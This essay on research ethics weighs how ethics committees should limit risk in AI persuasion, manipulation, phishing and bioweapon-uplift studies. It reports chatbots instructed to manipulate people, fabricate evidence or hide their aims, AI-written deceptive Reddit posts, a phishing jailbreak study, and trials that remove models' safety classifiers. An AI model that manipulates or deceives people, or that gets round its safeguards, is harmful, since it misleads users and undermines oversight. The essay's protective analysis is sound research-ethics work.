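Screening is the safeguard most likely to damage the research. Kim and colleagues wanted people whom the stereotype had hurt, because outsiders might miss its subtler forms. They asked applicants to describe such experiences and turned away seven who showed signs of hyperarousal, a state of constant alertness common after trauma. They were therefore looking for people with painful memories but no apparent after-effects.

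It seems right for a committee to exclude people for current symptoms or a clinician's specific concern about the material, but not for belonging to a stigmatised group or having once been ill. A broad ban would repeat the mistake of treating everyone as an "eggshell participant". It would also leave the testing to people the model's insults don't affect, who may find fewer of the faults that hurt users. In earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite, people judged the same conversation more harmful when it stereotyped their own group.

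In Gauthier and colleagues' study, the best predictor of later symptoms was how often people had negative thoughts about themselves and their future. Screening out applicants who score highly on this measure would exclude many who would never have become ill, and an employer could misuse the scores. It would be better for an independent clinician to keep the answers and use them to decide who needs closer attention.

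Some of the people a study excludes will have knowledge it needs, and researchers can use that knowledge in safer ways. A survivor of sexual abuse who still has nightmares could help decide which harms matter most, or describe a good reply to a frightened child, without seeing the model's worst output. Even if the researchers insist that only she can do the testing, her knowledge increases the study's benefit but doesn't raise the ceiling on her risk.

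The committee should also ask who takes over the work when a tester drops out. On the team where women gradually replaced men, managers protected the people who objected by passing the pornography to colleagues they expected to put up with it. When a tester drops out of a task because it is harming her, the company should cut the hours or change the task before reassigning it.

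## Applying the ceiling to persuasion and manipulation studies

A company can show red-teamers a sample of the worst material before they take the job, but researchers testing whether a chatbot can talk people into a false belief usually can't be that open without spoiling the result. Participants in these studies may leave with a false belief or a new voting intention, become dependent on a chatbot, or feel manipulated. None of these harms counts towards Resnik's 1% limit unless it leads to severe illness, injury or death. Most persuasion studies will therefore pass both risk limits, and a committee that checks only those limits will approve some studies it should refuse.

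*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two kinds of harm. Outcome harm is a change in belief or behaviour that goes against the person's own interests. Process harm is the manipulation itself, which gets around someone's ability to reason instead of offering evidence she can examine and reject. On this account, process harm occurs even when the attempt fails. A ceiling on risk doesn't help with process harm, because a manipulation study sets out to manipulate people and the probability is close to 100%. Consent deals with it better, because someone who has agreed to let a chatbot try to manipulate her for half an hour has much less to complain about than someone who hasn't.

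A change of mind is not always a harm. A participant who changes her view of a tax because the chatbot gave her accurate figures has lost nothing. The committee should worry about false beliefs, especially ones that participants may act on, such as a belief that their medicine is poisoning them.

### Experiments on people who never agreed

In Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, the best-known precedent, the company altered users' news feeds to test whether positive or negative posts from friends affected their moods. *Making decisions in the face of uncertainty*, part of the digital social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, says the plan covered about 700,000 people. Swissinfo reports that academics, lawyers and politicians criticised the experiment in 2014, and that Facebook later admitted it had conducted the study in the wrong way. Nobody publicly tracked adverse events, so we still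 don't know whether the experiment triggered depression in anyone.

In 2025, it emerged that a University of Zurich team had secretly posted AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots made more than a thousand comments, and their invented identities included a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. iAfrica reports that the researchers falsely told the AI that users had given informed consent, and that a draft of the findings rated the AI comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

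The researchers had taken the plan to a faculty ethics committee in April 2024. The experiment was one of four studies in a project, and a university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) that the project was about using AI to reduce political polarisation. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding. The university stood by its approval and gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

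Neither risk limit would have stopped this experiment, because reading an invented comment on a debating forum rarely causes serious illness. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* quotes the researchers' defence that the benefits outweighed the risks. That is an argument about proportionality, which can't replace consent. The secrecy also took away much of the study's benefit, since the team didn't publish the results. With the moderators' agreement, the researchers could have invited members to an experiment in which some replies would come from machines. They could also have paid volunteers to debate on a copy of the forum. Either design would have been less realistic, but the team could have published what it found.

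### Misleading people who have agreed

Most researchers ask for consent but withhold some information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest political experiments so far, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They used 19 language models to try to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Three ethics bodies approved the work, and the consent form said that participants might talk with an AI model. Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Their participants knew beforehand that they would be speaking with AI, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

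Other studies have misled participants more. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which researchers told some people that they were chatting with another participant, although a language model wrote all the replies. Akbulut and colleagues told some of their 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India that they were testing an investment or health platform. The funds and supplements were fictional, as were the charities in a separate political task, and participants could not leave the browser window to look them up.

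Researchers can reasonably hide which side the chatbot will argue, or which of several methods it will use. They should not hide anything that affects the risk or would lead a sensible person to refuse, such as that the chatbot may lie or that the conversation will be about suicide. The consent form can still warn participants that the study will mislead them about something and that researchers will explain it afterwards, so that people who object can decline.

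The committee should also ask whether researchers can undo what a misled participant does. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, nobody could buy a harmful supplement, because the supplements didn't exist. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions. The researchers told the AI to persuade people to sign without revealing that aim, and 14,779 British adults took part across two studies. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. About 80% of participants were in the persuasion groups, so this comes to roughly 2,400 extra signatures.

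The researchers debriefed participants afterwards but couldn't withdraw a petition signature for anyone who regretted it, because they had protected participants' privacy by not storing names and email addresses. The harm was probably small, since the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A safer design would hold each signature for a day after the debriefing and submit it only if the participant confirmed it.

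#### Whether the lies are necessary

Telling a chatbot to fabricate information or manipulate people doesn't always make it more persuasive. In one part of the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues compared a model told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, with one given only a hidden goal. In the political task, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained such a tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's, but the two models often had similar effects on what people believed and did.

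Researchers should therefore test the more honest version first and add lies only if the study's question requires them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, for example, describes an experiment in which researchers told ChatGPT to correct economic misconceptions as persuasively as it could, but not to fabricate evidence or deceive.

#### Simulated phishing

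Phishing studies have to deceive participants, because a message labeled as fake can't test whether people would fall for a real one. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers agreed to a "behavioral study on emails", and an ethics board approved the study. Each received one to three AI-written messages, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link, which took them straight to a page explaining the study.

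Clicking did no damage, but the paper describes a debriefing only for those who clicked. The other 96 volunteers had also received false messages and deserved to know which ones. A Reuters journalist helped to recruit and interview volunteers, so a committee should require researchers to get separate permission before a reporter learns who was fooled. The committee should also check the tone of the explanation page. One person who clicked was an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently almost lost money in a real scam, and an older person in that position may conclude that they can no longer manage their own affairs. The page could say that about one volunteer in nine clicked.

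### Whether a debriefing works

Ethics committees often accept deception if researchers reveal it afterwards. But participants may still believe a claim after being told it was false, so researchers need to measure whether they do.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. In most of the experiments, they allowed the AI to invent evidence. They warned participants in the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) deemed the work exempt from full review.

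In the first experiment, the AI that argued for the theory raised belief by an average of 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Participants then read a notice that they had probably been exposed to false claims, and confirmed that they understood. After that, they talked with a second AI that had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted each false claim in it. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below its starting level. One participant in a later experiment began at 49% confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99%, and ended at 10%.

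About 7% of the people who heard the case for a conspiracy moved at least 40 points towards believing it, and these averages don't show whether the correction reversed that change for all of them. The first conversation also increased trust in AI and belief in conspiracy theories that it hadn't mentioned, but the reported results of the correction cover only the theory under discussion. In the first three experiments, people who heard the case against a conspiracy received no corrective conversation, although 11.8% of the claims supporting that case in the first experiment were false. The fourth experiment corrected both groups.

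The researchers also measured the correction's effect immediately, and nobody knows how much of it lasts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested AI conversations in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life and the assassination of Charlie Kirk. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about those events. One to two months later, some analyses found less belief in other conspiracy theories, but others did not.

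An ordinary debriefing may do much less than a point-by-point correction. Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed everyone in their 2025 experiments, but 36% to 42% of one model's persuasive effect remained when they contacted participants a month later. This lasting effect isn't a harm where the AI's arguments were sound, but fact-checking software rated 19% of the claims inaccurate, or about 89,000 over the whole project.

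Before a study begins, a committee can set a test of whether the correction undoes the false persuasion. For example, the study might continue past its first 300 people only if, after the correction, their average belief in the false claim is no higher than at the start and nobody remains 40 points or more above their own starting point. By the rule of three, meeting the second condition would put the share of people left with a large false belief below about 1%. The researchers should then ask the same people about the claim again after a month, and offer anyone who still believes it a conversation with someone who knows the subject.

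Studies also need a way to debrief people who leave early. In the petition experiments, 640 people dropped out after the researchers assigned them to a group. Some may have left before any exchange with the AI, but others may have encountered its arguments and missed the debriefing at the end. Researchers can send the debriefing to everyone, including those who quit, through the recruitment platform.

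### Chatbots that people return to every day

A month of daily conversations with a chatbot might change someone's social life, though a single conversation about a tax is unlikely to. Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI tested the effects of daily use in a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice, and some talked to a voice designed to be emotionally engaging. The researchers also varied whether people discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's account of the same trial, says that a commercial ethics board approved it and that participants gave explicit consent and received $100 for completing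 it.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study but spent less time with other people. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have affected the results, and a committee can't tell how much risk the study added.

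Average loneliness scores also can't show whether anyone became seriously ill. If researchers had followed all 981 people and found no serious harm, the rule of three would put the risk below about 0.3%. To make that claim, they would have to ask about psychiatric illness and self-harm during the trial and for some months afterwards.

#### Screening for psychosis and self-harm

The people most likely to be hurt may be a small minority. Suppose 1 in 200 participants is prone to psychosis, and a study in which an AI argues for conspiracy theories gives each of them a 1% chance of a serious episode but doesn't harm anyone else. Among 77,000 people, 385 would be at risk and about four would have an episode. The average risk would be 1 in 20,000, but each of the 385 would be at the 1% limit. A committee should therefore apply the limit to the most vulnerable group researchers can identify, as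 well as to the average.

How much screening a study needs depends on what participants will do. It would be intrusive and pointless to ask everyone in a nine-minute chat about rail fares whether they have ever heard voices. An AI that insists the government is secretly controlling people's minds could feed a persecutory delusion, so a study that uses one should exclude people with past or present psychosis. A study in which participants use a companion chatbot for a month should also ask about recent self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Researchers should still offer paid work to people they exclude, and give anyone who reports suicidal thoughts a way to reach help immediately.

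Excluding everyone who is lonely would be a mistake, because lonely people are among those researchers most need to understand. Fang and colleagues found worse outcomes among people who became attached to others easily and people who saw the chatbot as a friend. Researchers can watch such participants more closely. They can also track each person's daily use of the chatbot and have staff call anyone whose use climbs sharply.

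Researchers shouldn't rely on the chatbot to respond to a participant's distress. Fang and colleagues used software to classify their chatbot's replies and found that both voice versions sometimes overlooked a user's distress and failed to suggest contacting another person. Researchers should also plan how the study will end. A participant who has grown attached to an experimental companion may be upset to lose it, so they could reduce her access gradually and keep checking on her afterwards.

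### Whether AI persuasion is part of daily life

More than a billion people use AI, so a sponsor may argue that being persuaded by a chatbot is now an ordinary risk and that a persuasion study poses no more than minimal risk. This is plausible for some studies, such as those in which an unmodified chatbot gives its honest view of a policy, because participants have very similar conversations at home.

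The claim that participants face only an everyday risk is much less plausible for the studies that safety researchers most want to run. These studies test what a chatbot could do if someone set it to persuade, which isn't how most people encounter one. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli reviews experiments in which AI out-persuades experts and finds no evidence of similar persuasion outside them. Simon, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), also thinks real-world influence may be harder to achieve. One reason may be that people give chatbots less attention outside experiments, where they aren't paid to keep talking. If strong AI persuasion is rare in daily life, a sponsor can't classify it as an everyday risk.

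Committees can check the claim by measuring. *Bit by Bit* suggests that Facebook's researchers could have compared the emotional content of the altered news feeds with that of ordinary ones. If the two were similar, the experiment would have met the minimal-risk standard, even though nobody knew the absolute risk. Researchers can do the same with a chatbot by having the unmodified version discuss the study's topics and comparing its share of false claims with the study version's. In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, the share of false claims when models argued for conspiracy theories ranged from 3.6% for GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to do so, to 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. A study using GPT-5.2 might pass the comparison, but one using Gemini 3 Pro almost certainly wouldn't.

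A risk can be common in daily life and still be unacceptable in a study. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over lost nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, but that doesn't entitle researchers to defraud older people. Heiding and Lermen's study is acceptable on this point because its links were harmless, unlike a real scammer's. How common a risk is also has no bearing on consent in a case like Zurich's. Reddit users may meet bots and liars every day without having agreed to meet more of them for research.

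### Advertising, canvassing and sales

The dangerous jobs used earlier as comparators are a poor guide to the risks of persuasion studies. Their statistics count deaths and injuries, which these studies rarely cause. Participants may not notice that they are being manipulated, whereas loggers can see the physical hazards they face. A logging accident also mostly hurts the logger, but a vote changed by a study affects other people too.

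Accepted forms of persuasion are a closer comparison. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds in an experiment with 5,267 people, and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. On that evidence, talking with it would expose a participant to no more influence than an evening of television before an election. But later models are stronger. Tadepalli reports that the effects in Lin and colleagues' experiments were several times as large as those of typical political advertisements.

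Canvassing resembles these studies more closely because it is a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. According to Tadepalli, the AI moved opinions about five points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. People may also defend themselves less well against an AI. When Tomaino's participants thought they were talking to one, they argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it, and it persuaded them more. A committee therefore can't assume that an approach people tolerate from a canvasser is equally safe when a chatbot uses it.

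Researchers can ask the public whether persuasion by an AI seems as acceptable as persuasion by a person. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) had people imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot was using persuasion techniques to change their opinion on an issue. *Bit by Bit* recommends a similar survey before a study starts, in which researchers describe the plan and ask people whether they would want someone they care about to take part and whether the researchers should go ahead. Such a survey can't measure risk, but it can reveal that people object to a deception the researchers thought trivial.

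Sales may be the most useful comparison, because the law has long distinguished hard selling from fraud. A salesperson may flatter a customer and dwell on a product's strengths, but may not invent test results or pretend to be a doctor. A study in which the AI stays within those rules needs ordinary consent and a debriefing. If the AI fabricates evidence or takes a false identity, participants should also consent to deception in advance, and researchers should correct any false beliefs and measure whether the correction worked.

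Comparisons with advertising and canvassing cannot set a ceiling on serious harm, because people who watch advertisements or answer the door to canvassers are not accepting danger for other people's benefit. These comparisons can only show how much influence people already tolerate.

### Small risks in very large studies

This table shows how many serious harms to expect in studies of different sizes, at two hypothetical levels of risk to each participant. The true risk of a short political chat is probably far below both.

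| Study | Participants | Serious harms at 1 in 10,000 each | Serious harms at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing of older volunteers | 108 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Four weeks with a chatbot | 981 | 0.1 | 10 |
| AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories | 3,996 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation study | 10,101 | 1 | 101 |
| Political persuasion, 2025 | 76,977 | 7.7 | 770 |
| Facebook's emotional contagion experiment | about 700,000 | 70 | 7,000 |

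At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per participant, the 2025 political experiments would be expected to seriously harm nearly eight people, and the chance of at least one case would be over 99.9%. At Resnik's limit, the expected number harmed would be 770, which no finding about political persuasion could plausibly justify. For a study this large, proportionality requires a far lower individual risk than the ceiling allows. If the committee would accept at most a 10% chance of any serious harm across the study, each participant's risk has to be below about 1 in 730,000.

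No study of this size could prove that its risk was so low. Even if researchers followed all 76,977 people and found no serious harm, the rule of three would only put the risk below about 1 in 26,000. The committee therefore has to rely on reasoning about what happens to participants. It can be fairly confident that discussing rail fares for nine minutes won't make anyone ill, but much less confident when the topic is whether life is worth living.

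It can also control sample size. *Bit by Bit* points out that researchers usually calculate sample size to make sure a study isn't too small, and argues that they should also use the calculation to make sure it isn't too big. The number of participants needed rises with the square of the precision required, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. In the 2025 experiments, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, while tailoring the message to the individual added only 0.43. Other things being equal, detecting the effect of tailoring takes about 480 times as many people as detecting the average persuasive effect.

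Running a very large study to detect a small effect can be worthwhile. For example, it took a large study to show that AI gained little persuasive power from tailoring its arguments to each person, which many people had feared would make it most persuasive. But the sponsor should have to explain why such a small effect matters. If only one part of a study needs tens of thousands of people, the researchers can use harmless topics for that part and limit false or distressing claims to a much smaller group.

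### Effects on elections and communities

Participants can accept risks to themselves, but they can't consent on behalf of other voters. Vanguard reports that about one in 25 Americans and roughly one in ten Canadians and Poles in Lin and colleagues' experiments changed their voting intention. A third of the persuasive effect in the United States remained after a month.

Suppose 2,000 participants in one American district talk to a chatbot that supports one candidate a month before an election. If one in 25 says they will switch to that candidate, and a third of those switches last, about 27 votes change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and adds it to the other, so the margin moves by about 54. That would rarely matter in a national election, but it could decide a local one. The real effect may be smaller, because people don't always vote the way they say they will.

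Researchers can easily reduce this risk by assigning equal numbers of people to each side and spreading participants across many districts, or by running the study after the vote. Equal assignment works less well if the AI is better at arguing for one side, so researchers should check the results as they come in and stop the study if the effects are lopsided. If the study has to take place during a campaign, the committee should cap the number of participants in each district at a level that couldn't plausibly change the election result.

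Communities need a different kind of protection, because one participant's conduct can affect people outside the study. To test whether people would spread conspiracy theories they had just heard, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts and say how likely they would be to share them, so nobody had to publish a falsehood. The AI that argued for conspiracies changed what participants believed but had little effect on what they said they would share.

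The Zurich team posted its falsehoods on a public forum. Members may have offered sympathy to an assault survivor who didn't exist, or taken advice from an invented trauma counsellor. Readers may now suspect real survivors who post there of being bots. Researchers who want to work in a live community should first get permission from the people who run it and give members a way to opt out. They should also agree with the moderators on how to label or remove the AI's posts when the study ends.

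## Applying the ceiling to misuse studies

The risk to bystanders in a persuasion study is usually a few changed votes, but a participant in a misuse study might later use what she learned to hurt people. The two limits used so far, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and a 1% risk of any serious harm, are for people who have agreed to take part, so a committee has to assess the danger to participants and the danger to everyone else separately.

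Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon to see whether AI helps, so they either choose a harmless task that needs similar skills or ask for a written plan that nobody will carry out. The difference AI makes to participants' results is called uplift.

### Two laboratory studies and a planning exercise

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Its 153 participants, recruited around Boston, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

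Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Advarra, a commercial ethics committee, approved the trial. Participants gave written consent and completed safety training online and in person. They received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. Hong and colleagues don't say how much participants were paid or whether anyone was injured.

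*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day biology task, five with ChatGPT and five with only the internet. Given two attempts, four of the five with ChatGPT finished, as did three of the five without it. Staff helped participants who got stuck. Ten participants are too few to show whether AI made a difference. The laboratory's ethics board approved the work.

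The largest of the three studies involved no laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with limited training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The researchers gave each participant a fictional attacker to play, with a life history and a route to extremism. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which writers had used AI. The model being tested, which was unreleased, met the study's threshold for material uplift only on radiological topics. Its developer, Amazon, changed the model and its content filters before wider release, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a repeat test. Gupta and colleagues don't mention an ethics committee, consent or payment, although they may have arranged all three.

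A committee will find little about participants' safety in the methods literature. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. All nine challenges they identified concern the validity of the results, partly because the interviewers asked about methods. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines under five principles. Four of the principles are about validity and one is about transparency. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with practitioners, seven of which dealt with worst-case misuse. The researchers didn't expect to publish three of the 16, for commercial or security reasons, so if someone was hurt in one of those three, the next committee may never hear about it.

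### What participants risk

#### Accidents

Laboratory workers are the natural comparison group for a study like Hong's because they use the same equipment and rooms. They also do much of their work for other people's benefit, and safety officers monitor the danger they face.

Infections among laboratory workers are rare. Walker and Campbell's survey of British laboratories in 1994 and 1995 found nine infections in about 55,000 person-years, or 16.2 per 100,000. A similar survey covering 1988 and 1989 found 82.7 per 100,000. Many of these workers handled samples from sick patients, so their rate should overstate the danger of a study that uses harmless organisms. Injuries are more common. For 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 2.4 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in American private industry. That average includes warehouses and building sites, and many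 recordable injuries heal quickly.

These rates come mostly from trained people, but misuse studies deliberately recruit novices. To imitate someone learning alone, Hong and colleagues gave participants safety training but no technical instruction. Participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They worked in a laboratory at biosafety level 2 of 4, which is equipped for moderately hazardous organisms.

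AI can add to the danger by giving wrong instructions. When Romero-Severson and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, it often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. That mistake is harmless, but a confident one about heat or pressure might not be, and a novice is less likely to notice it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues rightly conclude that the task has to be safe even when people do it wrong. A task is unacceptable if a likely mistake would combine two harmless materials into a dangerous one, even if the correct procedure is harmless. They also want someone to watch participants at all times, with clear rules about when to step in. Hong and colleagues met much of this standard by choosing low-hazard organisms and keeping the tasks biologically separate.

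A misuse study about chemistry also shouldn't stock highly flammable chemicals, even as decoys. Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant, died in 2009 after such a chemical caught fire in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Committees can also ask whether researchers need to withhold so much training. If both groups learn how to use the equipment safely, the comparison between them is still fair. The training makes the study a slightly less realistic model of a person working alone, but preventing a serious injury is worth that loss.

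#### Legal trouble and monitoring

The University of Oregon's *Risks to Participants* lists legal, social and economic harms alongside physical and psychological ones. Most studies can deal with the legal, social and economic harms by keeping data confidential. These harms matter more in misuse studies because a participant's ordinary work would look criminal to someone who didn't know about the study. Participants in Gupta and colleagues' exercise wrote their attack plans in the first person. If a plan leaked with its writer's name attached, the writer might have to explain it to the police or an employer.

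The sponsor should therefore store names separately from plans and chats, and give every participant a letter confirming what she was asked to do. It should also arrange study accounts with the AI developer, so that an automated system doesn't report her for following instructions. American researchers can apply for a certificate of confidentiality, which helps protect sensitive data from a subpoena, but the University of Oregon warns that these certificates may have limits. The consent form should state plainly what the researchers will do if somebody reveals a real intention to hurt people.

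Participants also have to accept close monitoring. Hong and colleagues recorded searches, chats and the time people spent in each application, partly to stop the internet group from using AI. They used devices supplied by the study, which is much better than installing tracking software on someone's own phone. Some of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Participants should likewise be able to report a spill or a cut at any time without losing pay, particularly if there is a bonus for finishing.

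#### Knowledge that participants can't give back

Withdrawing from a study doesn't erase what a participant learned in it. Most people who take a short course in growing cells will never think about it again, but someone who has spent six hours planning a mass killing in character may find it harder to forget. The risks of moral injury described for red-teamers apply to her too, and she may worry that others will suspect her if an attack like the one she planned ever happens. Gupta and colleagues assigned each participant to a facilitator, whose duties included checking in with participants, solving technical problems and reviewing the plans. A committee should also ask for someone with clinical training.

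### What everyone else risks

An accident can hurt people outside the laboratory if a participant carries an infection home. Researchers can nearly eliminate this risk by using organisms that don't cause disease. A committee should reject any study that would have novices handle a contagious pathogen, because the participants' families and neighbours would share the risk without having agreed to it.

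Misuse is harder to assess because the probability is tiny and the harm could be enormous. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one participant in a million would ever attempt a mass attack, that the study raises her chance of success by one percentage point, and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people. With 153 participants, the expected number of deaths is

153 × 0.000001 × 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 0.0015

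If participants died at the average rate for American workers, the expected number of deaths among them during the study would be about 0.0004. On these numbers, bystander risk is almost four times the participants' risk of death. Nobody knows the true values, and a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold.

A limit on individual risk doesn't help here. If the 0.0015 expected deaths are spread over a country of 300 million people, each person's added risk is about 1 in 200 billion, far below any standard for minimal risk. The same would be true of a study a thousand times as dangerous. The committee has to look at total expected harm, and since it can't estimate that harm well, it should concentrate on what participants take away from the study.

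#### What participants could have learned anyway

When a study might teach participants dangerous skills, it is reasonable to subtract the risk from what they could learn elsewhere. If an ordinary evening class teaches the same skills, the study adds almost nothing to what a would-be attacker can do. This differs from the earlier case of distress, where it seemed wrong to let a red-teaming sponsor subtract what testers might experience in their next job.

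On this test, Hong and colleagues' trial looks fairly safe. Its tasks use common laboratory skills, and only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. Gupta and colleagues' planning exercise is more worrying, although it involved no laboratory work. Its participants worked on the harmful task itself, with help from an unreleased model. The researchers also excluded complete beginners from three of the four topics, partly because beginners couldn't turn the model's guidance into action. That makes sense scientifically, but it means the guidance went to people more able to use it.

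Researchers often remove a model's safeguards for misuse studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that measuring a model's maximum performance may require giving participants a version without safeguards, or help in getting around them. A study of a heavily filtered model could miss what a determined attacker would get out of it. But participants then see answers that the developer has decided to withhold from the public.

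Researchers can limit what any one person learns. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting a task into independent segments, so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next. They suggest this to get better data, but researchers could also use it for security by giving each segment to different people. However, nobody would then attempt the whole sequence, which was the main thing Hong and colleagues wanted to measure. In a planning exercise, researchers can withhold the experts' grades from participants, who could otherwise learn which parts of their plan might work.

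The records also need protection. Gupta and colleagues' exercise produced 6,829 conversations with the model as well as the plans. Anyone who stole that archive could learn more than any single participant did. The sponsor should keep it off ordinary shared drives, log everyone who opens it, and set a date for destroying any records no longer needed for the analysis.

#### Vetting the participants

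Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. Their survey covered citizenship, age, military and organisational affiliation, education and experience with language models. Staff then checked every registrant by hand, but the stated purpose was to confirm that each person had the right level of knowledge for the study. Gupta and colleagues don't describe a criminal record check or say how they used the answers about citizenship. Hong and colleagues recruited through universities, social media and community events, and don't describe any security vetting. The Los Alamos volunteers already worked for a national security laboratory, which had presumably checked them when it hired them.

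Vetting has limited value because dangerous people are so rare. Suppose one registrant in 100,000 is dangerous, and screening catches 90% of dangerous people but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 2,000 registrants, it would flag about 100 harmless people and have less than a 2% chance of catching anyone dangerous. Strict screening would also encourage staff to rely on crude signs such as nationality, which is unfair and would improve security little.

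The right amount of vetting depends on what the participants will learn. American law requires a federal background check before anyone can handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Demanding that of someone who will grow harmless cells would be excessive. A similar check seems reasonable for a study that gives people an unfiltered model and asks them to plan an attack, with an independent office doing the check and telling the researchers only whether each person passed. Proof of identity and a short interview would be enough for a study like Hong's.

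#### Why older estimates may be too low

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. They note that newer models built for biology make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. Amazon judged its own model's help with radiological plans serious enough to fix before release. Gupta and colleagues also review earlier research, some of which found larger effects than Hong's. In one 2026 study with 57 novices, AI made people about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks.

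Stronger models raise the risk to bystanders because they give better answers and help more participants finish. Hong and colleagues assumed when planning their trial that 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At that rate, about 31 people would have left with the full set of skills, instead of the four who did. A committee shouldn't approve a new study on the grounds that participants in an earlier one learned very little.

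The model may change while a study is running. Hong and colleagues gave participants access to two new models that came out during the trial. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worry that such changes spoil the results. The changes also make the original risk assessment out of date, so the committee should approve named versions and require researchers to ask again before adding another.

### Who is responsible for bystander risk

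The Common Rule directs American ethics boards not to count the "long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they assess, which is awkward for misuse studies. Universities such as the University of Oregon repeat this instruction in their own guidance.

HHS illustrates the rule with effects on public policy. Without the rule, a board could block a study of welfare payments or policing because its members disliked what politicians might do with the results. Ethics boards also have no special skill in predicting how knowledge will spread.

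But under the rule, a board must weigh the importance of the knowledge a study may produce, which for a misuse study means its value in preventing attacks, and may not weigh the chance that the same knowledge will help an attacker. If a study found that one widely available model was far better than the rest at helping novices, the board would count the benefit of warning developers but not the risk that the finding would help an attacker choose a model.

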